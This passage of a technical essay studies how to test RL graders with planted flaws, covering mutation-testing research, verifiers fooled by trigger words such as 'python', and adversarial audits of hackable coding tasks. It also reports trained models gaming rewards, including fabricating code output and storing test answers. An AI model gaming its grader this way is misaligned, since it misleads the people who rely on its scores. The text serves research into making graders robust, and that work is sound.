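| Effect of the new test on coverage | Tests | Killed at least one new mutant | New mutants killed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 222 | 94% | 28 |
| Unchanged | 258 | 59% | 2 |

Coverage therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent link between mutants and real faults. For 182 of 194 faults, automatically generated test suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that didn't, even when each comparison counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

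Better operators would have covered 32 of the 95 uncoupled faults, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type in a function call. For the other 63, about one in six of all the faults studied, Just and colleagues found no obvious operator that would help. Of these, 37 were incorrect algorithms, which the developers had fixed by modifying or rewriting them. Others came from subtle properties of the code. For example, one program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when both are so small that the computer rounds their product to zero.

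### Does a better mutation score mean more bugs caught?

Larger test suites kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so the two rates could rise together even if mutants were unrelated to bugs. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) compared suites of equal size on C and Java programs and found only weak correlations between the two rates. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size.

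*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues against holding test suite size fixed. Developers usually add tests to meet some goal, such as killing a surviving mutant, so comparing random suites of equal size removes part of the benefit being measured. The paper concludes that size isn't a confounding variable.

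The same question applies to rubrics, with criteria in place of tests. A rubric with 30 criteria will probably catch more planted flaws and more real ones than a rubric with 7, whether or not the planted flaws are realistic. Comparing only rubrics of similar length would remove this effect, but it would also hide any benefit from adding criteria in response to surviving mutants, so it seems best to report results both with and without that restriction.

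Operators also differ a lot in how realistic their mutants are. Gay and Salahirad applied 31 operators to the exact lines that developers had changed to fix 144 bugs, which gave 32,002 mutants. Only 9.9% were strongly coupled to the bug, meaning that they made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. About half of the bugs had at least one such mutant. Keeping only the operators with the highest typical coupling would have removed 81% of the mutants and still left a diverse set. Someone testing a grader could choose operators the same way, once there are real errors to compare them with.

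### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that no fixed rule would produce, such as one that counts a table's columns instead of its rows. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written mutants with rule-based ones on 851 real Java bugs. The table shows two rule-based tools, Major and PIT, and two ways of prompting a language model. BugFarm is an existing method, and LLMut is the study's own prompt, which includes example mutations.

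| | Major | PIT | BugFarm with GPT-4o | LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs matched by at least one mutant | 66.9% | 40.1% | 58.6% | 91.1% |
| Mutants killed by a test that exposes the bug | 38.9% | 23.5% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| Mutants that fail all of the bug's tests and no others | 9.6% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 11.2% |

LLMut matched far more bugs than the rules did, but BugFarm matched fewer than Major, so using a language model doesn't by itself guarantee more matches. The last row hardly varies, meaning a typical mutant from LLMut is only slightly more likely than one from a rule to closely replicate the bug.

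The first row also depends on how many mutants a tool makes, since each one is another chance to match the bug. In this study, LLMut with GPT-4o made about 38 mutants per bug and matched 90% of the bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* later ran LLMut with the same model on two sets of bugs and used a very similar measure. LLMut made about nine usable mutants per bug on one set and matched 30% of the bugs, while on the other it made fewer than two per bug and matched 7%.

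*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* introduces a system called SMART. To mutate a piece of code, SMART finds similar bugs in a collection of 130,000 real ones and shows them to the model as examples. It also splits the code into small chunks and trains the model on mutants known to resemble real bugs. SMART raised the average detection rate from 57.9% to 92.6%, but the share of mutants killed by a bug-exposing test rose only from 53.1% to 54.9%. Chunking helped most, and looking up real bugs added little once the code was in chunks. The study therefore gives weaker support for learning from real bugs than the jump in detection suggests.

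### When a model makes its own mistakes

For a grader, the relevant real errors are those the current policy makes before any training against that grader. (Training can later produce quite different flaws, as it did with the physics response.) Mohammadi ran a small check of this sort for the simulated refund desk. A 14-billion-parameter model handled 60 requests under the same written procedure, and a program checked each run against the rules and the correct outcome.

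The program found faults in 13 runs, all of them early stops, in which the agent ended the case before finishing the procedure. The planted set had six fault types in equal numbers, so its mix was badly wrong for this agent. However, the program couldn't detect two of the six types, so it may have missed some natural cases of those.

A wrong mix is easy to correct by reweighting the results for each type. The judge that checks every step flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%), but only 6 of 13 natural ones (46%). In all 7 that it passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and gave the customer an answer that reads like a resolution. None of the planted faults followed this pattern. The planted early stops ended with a holding message, which makes it fairly obvious that the case is still open.

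Even the ranking of the two judges depends on which set of faults is used. With planted faults of all types, the judge that checked every step had a paired discrimination of 0.83, compared with 0.16 for the judge that read only the reply. On the agent's own runs, the reply-only judge did slightly better.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the reply | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 | 0.46 |
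| Checks every step | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 | 0.38 |

I would not choose a judge on the basis of this table.

Ten of the 13 faulty runs came from a single scenario, in which the customer had already received a refund, and none had a clean parent for comparison. The four other runs flagged by the step-checking judge each repeated a call, so some of those flags may be correct. The drop from 88% to 46% is harder to dismiss because, even with only 13 runs, the 95% interval for the natural early stops is about 23% to 71%, which excludes 88%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for so many runs sharing a scenario. Faults with the same label can differ a lot in how easy they are to catch.

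### Errors that match the model's own

A natural remedy is to make planted errors look more like the model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this unusually thoroughly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, though their aim was to train models to correct themselves, not to test a grader.

They worked with three small models on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained the models on correct worked solutions, studied the mistakes the models still made, and wrote rules to imitate those mistakes, such as dropping a carry or changing one digit. They then trained new copies of the models on solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models were not trained to produce the wrong step, so that they would learn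 to notice errors without learning to make them.

A multiplication experiment tested how well planted errors matched real ones, using 100 faulty solutions from each model. For the first wrong step in each solution, 10,000 planted errors were drawn. The model's exact mistake appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases.

The training still had little effect on multiplication accuracy. On Sudoku, two of the three models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models partial solutions that stopped just after an error, and counted how often the models recognised the error.

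| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the model-made errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. The model-made errors came from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

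Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to where the errors occur. The rules placed errors at random steps, including many that the model would have got right, whereas the model's own errors occur at steps that are hard for it. A dropped carry, for example, is easier to notice in a sum you can do than in one you would have got wrong yourself.

The result shows that a list of realistic errors isn't enough if they appear in unrealistic places. It doesn't show that planted errors are useless for testing graders, because a grader is usually a different and often stronger model than the policy, and nobody has to train it on planted errors before testing it. The models here were also tiny by current standards. The risk from misplaced errors is greatest when the judge and the policy are the same model or closely related ones, because the judge may then find the same steps difficult. The result also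 applies directly to anyone who trains a judge on mutated responses, since a high score on new mutants could be a poor measure of how well the judge catches the policy's own mistakes.

A tester can make planted errors more like real ones by placing them where the policy tends to make mistakes. For example, the tester could have the policy attempt a maths problem 20 times, then plant the error at a step that often goes wrong.

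### Mined and handwritten operators

Operators mined from real responses reproduce mistakes that a model actually made. They can include flaws that a person wouldn't think of, and they give some idea of which flaws are common. Yang and colleagues mined Mubric's 201 operators this way, and replacing them with operators invented for each task made the revised rubrics worse.

A mined operator preserves the kind of mistake a model made but not its context. When Mubric applies the operator to a response to a different task, it may put the error where no model would make it, which is the problem Wu and colleagues ran into. Mined operators also go out of date, and they may never have matched the mistakes of the policy in question. The best source is a recent sample of the policy's own responses.

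Rare flaws are the main argument for writing operators by hand. If a flaw occurs in one response out of 10,000, the chance that it appears at all in a sample of 1,000 is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 responses, a sample needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of including it even once. Yet a training run that generates a million responses would contain about 100 examples, and some rare flaws are serious, like leaving out the warning about mixing bleach with other products. A safety expert needs only a minute to write an operator that removes that warning. Handwritten operators can also target a known weakness of the grader, as Abrich's duplicate payments did.

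Language models can do some of this targeting automatically. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a short Python program and its tests, and asks it to write a bug that the tests miss. A much larger set of tests then checks that the bug is real. The models succeeded on 87.7% of attempts on one benchmark and 79.1% on another, compared with 12.2% and 23.0% when they got the same prompt without the tests. The equivalent for a grader is to show a model the rubric and ask for a bad response that would still get full marks.

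Flaws chosen this way, like the mutants Google shows its developers, can help repair a grader but can't be used to estimate how often it fails. Mined operators are better suited to that estimate.

Neither kind can easily imitate a response that takes the wrong approach from the start. An answer might explain clearly and accurately how to treat the wrong illness, and no small edit to a good answer would produce it. These responses resemble the incorrect algorithms that mutants couldn't represent in Java. How common they are depends on the policy and the task, and the simplest way to test a grader on them is to use real examples.

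### How to check planted flaws against real ones

The method that Just and colleagues used for software would transfer fairly well to graders. They took each bug together with its fix and removed any unrelated changes, so that the two versions of the program differed only by the bug. They then planted mutants in the fixed version. With responses, the study could go like this:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, before it trains against the grader.
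2. Have experts find the errors and correct one error at a time, changing as little as possible. The version without the error serves as the clean parent.
3. Plant an error of the same type in the clean parent, using an operator and not the original mistake.
4. Have each grader score all three versions separately, several times and in random order.
5. Compare the real and planted errors by type, and compare how the two sets rank the graders.

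The graders being tested shouldn't be used to find the errors in step 2, or the sample will contain mostly errors that they can catch. Experts will miss some errors too, so the real set will still be somewhat too easy. Collecting real errors also takes a lot of work. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and could use only 357. Responses that need a complete rewrite have no nearby clean parent, so they should go in a separate group and be compared with good responses to the same prompts.

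Here are some invented results for one grader, with paired discrimination for each type of error:

| Error type | Real errors | Planted errors | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 0.78 | 0.80 | Use planted errors freely |
| Unsupported claim | 0.35 | 0.82 | Rewrite the operator, because its errors are too easy |
| Missing safety warning | Too few to measure | 0.40 | Keep the operator, but don't treat the result as an estimate |
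| Wrong approach | 0.50 | No operator | Test with real responses only |

Two errors can have the same average detection rate even if different graders catch them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses a measure that would reveal this. It was designed for neural networks, where a test may detect a fault only some of the time, so it works with probabilities. Adapted to graders, it is:

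coupling strength = sum of min(planted, real) / sum of planted

Here "planted" and "real" are the probabilities that a given grader flags each error, and the sums run over all graders. Suppose three graders flag a planted error with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the matching real error with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The coupling strength is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.63. It would be 1 if every grader were at least as likely to flag the real error as the planted one. A grader that flags everything would push the result towards 1, so the calculation should exclude graders with high false alarm rates.

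Testing how graders rank requires more graders than most studies have used. The six configurations in the class-diagram experiment were too few for a convincing result. Combining five judge models with four rubrics would easily give 20 graders. Graders that share a judge or a rubric will tend to make similar mistakes, so the analysis should also check whether the ranking holds within each judge and each rubric.

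If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones but give the same ranking of graders, they can still be used to choose a grader, though not to estimate how many real errors it will miss. If the rankings disagree, as they did in Mohammadi's small sample, the choice should be based on the real errors. Planted errors would still help find gaps, because a grader that gives full marks to a serious flaw is worth fixing however rarely the policy produces that flaw.

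## Does a good score hold once a model is trained against the grader?

Errors sampled from the current policy test a grader better than planted ones, but training changes which errors the policy makes. A programmer who wants working code doesn't look for wrong programs that pass the tests, but reinforcement learning makes whatever the grader accepts more likely, and over thousands of updates this has much the same effect as searching for wrong answers that the grader accepts.

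Wrong acceptances do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a policy solves a problem 2% of the time and writes eight attempts. The chance that all eight are wrong is 0.98^8 ≈ 85%. If the grader wrongly accepts one attempt, that attempt is usually the only one rewarded, and the update pushes the policy towards it. If the policy solves the problem 80% of the time, correct attempts are nearly always rewarded alongside the wrong one.

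Enough of these updates can take responses a long way from any good answer, as happened with the physics bluff.

### What error rates predict

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and start from a simple model with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good responses that it rejects. Together they give a number called Youden's J:

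J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of bad responses and rejects 20% of good ones. A good response then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.1, and the difference of 0.7 is J. Only the difference matters, because training compares each response with the average of its group. If a quarter of the group is good, the average reward is 0.275, so good responses come out 0.525 above average and bad ones 0.175 below. With a perfect grader those figures would be 0.75 and 0.25, so this grader gives 70% of the full learning signal. (Many training algorithms also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which adds another factor.)

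J equals paired discrimination, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, because the catch rate is 1 minus the false positive rate and the false alarm rate is the false negative rate. A result from mutated responses applies to training only if the planted flaws are as hard to catch as the policy's own flaws and the original, unmutated responses resemble the policy's good responses.

Published error rates sometimes need converting before they go into the formula. For GPT-4o-mini on medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These must be shares of all verdicts, because they and the 82.9% of verdicts on which the judge agreed with the panel add up to 100%. If 30% of the criteria were really unmet, the false positive rate would be 10.3 / 30 = 34%, the false negative rate would be 6.8 / 70 = 10%, and J would be only 0.56.

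When errors are random, J predicts training fairly well. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that accuracy improves if J is above 0, drifts if it is 0 and gets worse if it is below 0. Any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and its size affects only the speed. But if training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the policy settles at a balance that depends on J.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of maths questions (a J of 0.2) still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The type of error also matters somewhat. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most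 were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Same average, different outcome

J is an average over the policy's current responses, and training can shift the policy towards responses that the grader gets wrong, because a grader's errors are rarely random. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it accepts anything containing a certain phrase. If 1 in 200 wrong answers contains the phrase, J is 0.995. If training then puts the phrase in every response, the unchanged grader accepts everything and J falls to 0.

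In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in controlled experiments. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could plant a chosen error in the verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
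|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The two word triggers are false positives that a model can exploit. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly all of them got full reward, so the models had little left to learn from and accuracy stalled. With "python", they wrote what looked like Python code, made up its output and gave that as the answer, which left them worse at arithmetic than before training.

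The false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered them. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, since Qwen switched to Chinese.

To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger

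The "true advantage" is how far a response's correct reward lies above or below its group's average, divided by the spread in the group. A positive value for responses with the trigger means they tend to be better than the others. A separate model was then trained for each of about 60 three-token phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

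| Phrase | Share of responses with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases tend to appear in equally bad answers, but one was common enough at the start for training to reinforce it, and the other died out. A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads with them and causes a plateau, even if it starts out rare.

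A verifier with a lower error rate can also lead to a worse result. Another experiment compared a verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The second accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training with it led to worse accuracy, probably because it consistently rewarded errors in one direction.

The harm from a flaw also depends on the policy. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment on a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word, so the flaw had no effect.

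Triggers that don't always work are much less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the trigger at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't fully explain it, because the measure uses true rewards and so doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs. A simpler explanation is that a trigger that works half the time earns less reward on average than a correct answer, which is always rewarded.

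For each flaw that survives, the number of repeat readings it survives is useful to someone testing a judge, because a majority vote treats two out of three the same as three out of three. The tester can also count how often the policy's current responses contain the flaw and check whether those responses are otherwise better or worse than average. A flaw that the judge consistently misses is much more urgent if it already appears in a tenth of the policy's responses than if it has never appeared.

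### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some consistent false positives barely affect training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. Half the runs used the benchmark's own tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other half used a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin of error before running the experiment, and graded both groups on new tasks with strict tests.

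The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

Zhang went through all 2,821 of those programs for the main model and confirmed that 48% had bugs. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as a mistake in the strict tests.

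The effect is probably small because these errors don't generalise. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one task doesn't help with the next. The models mostly kept making the mistakes they made before training. On 9 of the 11 tasks that Zhang checked, wrongly accepted programs from the untrained models gave the same wrong output at least as often as those from the trained models.

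The models also learned little that weak tests could reduce. Both groups gained only about two points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the improvement. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models in longer runs might well find a way to exploit weak tests that works across tasks.

### Planting flaws or searching for exploits

In adversarial search, an attacker (usually a language model) looks for a bad response that the grader will accept. This is closer to what training does than mutation testing is, because the search isn't limited to small changes.

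*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applies this method to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The attacker had to write a patch that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counted a task as hackable only if the two behaved differently.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Differs on an input the bug report describes |
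|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the reference on some obscure input and still be a valid fix. The last row is closest to training, where a policy normally can't see the reference.

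The comparison with the reference fix was essential because, when the attacker couldn't see the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. These are the adversarial version of equivalent mutants, and counting them as exploits would make good tests look bad.

Rajan also tried mutation testing on the graders of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters. Fixed rules damaged the reference outputs, for example by scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows, which gave 780 mutants for 40 tasks. Five of the 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong output. The direct attacks had beaten only one task out of 67, which wasn't one of those five. A more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task, beat none of the 61 tasks it finished.

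The two methods therefore found different faults. An attacker looks for a shortcut, whereas mutation tests whether the grader reacts to each part of the output, so it finds tolerances that are too wide and fields the grader doesn't check. Wide tolerances can be harmful. In the arithmetic experiments, when the grader accepted answers within 10%, one model lost 16 points and the other lost 39.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial search to repair rubrics over up to seven rounds. In each round, an attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A third model then revises the rubric, which must give the response a lower score and pass a review. Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics preferred the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets.

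| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no response | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes a response that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Full method | 77.09% |

The third version also skips the judge that confirms defects, so the last 4.29 points don't come from the adversarial aim alone. Still, the results fit what Yang and colleagues found with Mubric, where revising a rubric without mutants made it worse. In both studies, a concrete flawed response helped the revision model more than a general request for improvement. The sizes of the gains can't be compared because the studies used different tasks and judges.

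RubricArmor also trained three policies on its rubrics, a test that Mubric lacks. Compared with other ways to write rubrics, its method came first in 13 of 15 settings, but led by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. No one has yet trained otherwise identical policies on rubrics repaired with mutants and rubrics repaired with attacks, so we don't know which repair holds up better under training.

The repair needs its own check, whichever method finds the fault. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix. In one run, a judge model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

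### Re-testing on current responses

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of graders failing during training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. They had audited the environments before launch, but write that "the real test came during training". Over the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

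Some of the fixes dealt with crashes or broken tasks rather than reward hacks. But 60 environments had leaked some form of the reference answer to the model, and 16 gave a large part of the reward for a constant or trivial answer. In one of those 16, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score a constant answer earns.

Their audits took place every one to three days and covered tens of thousands of recent sessions. They scanned for known warning signs, looked for clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment to see what the work actually did. Examining the highest-scoring responses makes sense with rubric graders too, because a response that exploits the judge is likely to be among them.

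A grader can pass a re-test on a known exploit and still have a serious problem. After the developers closed one route to published solutions, 24 of 66 sessions in a later audit used another. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

One environment had a safeguard that resembles mutation testing. It graded programs again on altered copies of the test inputs to catch any that had stored the answers, but the alterations only renamed things and changed the spacing. One agent's stored answers matched all 518 altered inputs and earned 1,247 points, when the best honest score was 289. With stronger alterations, the share of inputs that the stored answers missed rose from 0% to 98.6%.

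Zarov and colleagues fixed many of the constant-answer problems by scoring with Youden's J. If 93% of the test cases should produce an error, a program that always reports an error is right 93% of the time. It catches every invalid case but also rejects every valid one, so its J is 1 − 1 = 0. They also recommend running trivial policies, such as one that returns nothing, through every grader to confirm that they score about zero. This takes minutes and works just as well for rubrics.

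Re-testing a grader matters even when the policy isn't exploiting it, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one verifier's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example of a routine check. Every 20 training steps, the current policy answers a separate set of prompts, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each answer. A widening gap between their scores is a sign that the policy is learning to tailor its answers to the training judge, while a constant gap may just mean that one judge is more lenient.

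A mutation test can run on the same schedule, with the policy's best current responses as the clean parents. This would show whether the judge still catches a missing warning or a false claim in the policy's current style. The test won't reveal a new kind of exploit by itself, so the second judge is also needed.

### What a test before training is still good for

Mutation testing before training is still useful, even if the policy tests the grader more thoroughly during the run, because the policy has already learned from any fault found partway through. The developers may then have to repair the grader and go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, quality on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

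A check before training can show which tasks will reward wrong programs. Zhang had each untrained model write 16 solutions per task and measured what share of the passing ones failed the strict tests. That share predicted which tasks would be a problem, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Tasks that the check marked as leaky later gave 45.9% of their rewards to programs that failed the strict tests, compared with 2.1% for the others. The check used the model's own errors rather than planted ones. It predicted where the wrong rewards would go, but not how much harm they would do. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the wrong rewards.

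Many of the later errors that rubric judges make are also predictable. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The proportions hardly changed during training, across subjects, or between a weak judge and a strong one, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Each type suggests a mutation operator that someone could write in advance.

| Judge's error | Share | Matching mutation operator |
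|---|---|---|
| Gives credit when only part of a criterion is met | 36.0% | Delete one of several required items |
| Treats something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | Delete the claim but keep the text that hints at it |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Replace a specific claim with a vague one on the same topic |

These operators test the judge, but the rubric can fail separately. Even with the stronger judge, other judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Adding false claims and padding to good responses could have exposed this flaw in the rubrics before training, as the false sentence about sesame oil did for the tahini rubric.

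Mutation is easier to repeat and interpret than adversarial search. These advantages matter more than price, because adversarial search is also cheap. Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on SWE-bench cost about $10 in model calls. Fixed rules produce the same mutants every time, so a change in the score comes from the grader. By contrast, Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run but 35 different ones in total. A surviving mutant also comes with a description of what the grader missed, whereas if an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the grader is sound or the attacker wasn't good enough.

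The two methods can inform each other. When a training run or an attacker finds an exploit, a developer can turn it into a mutation operator and use it to test every later version of the grader. Software teams similarly add a test for each bug they fix, so that they notice if it returns.
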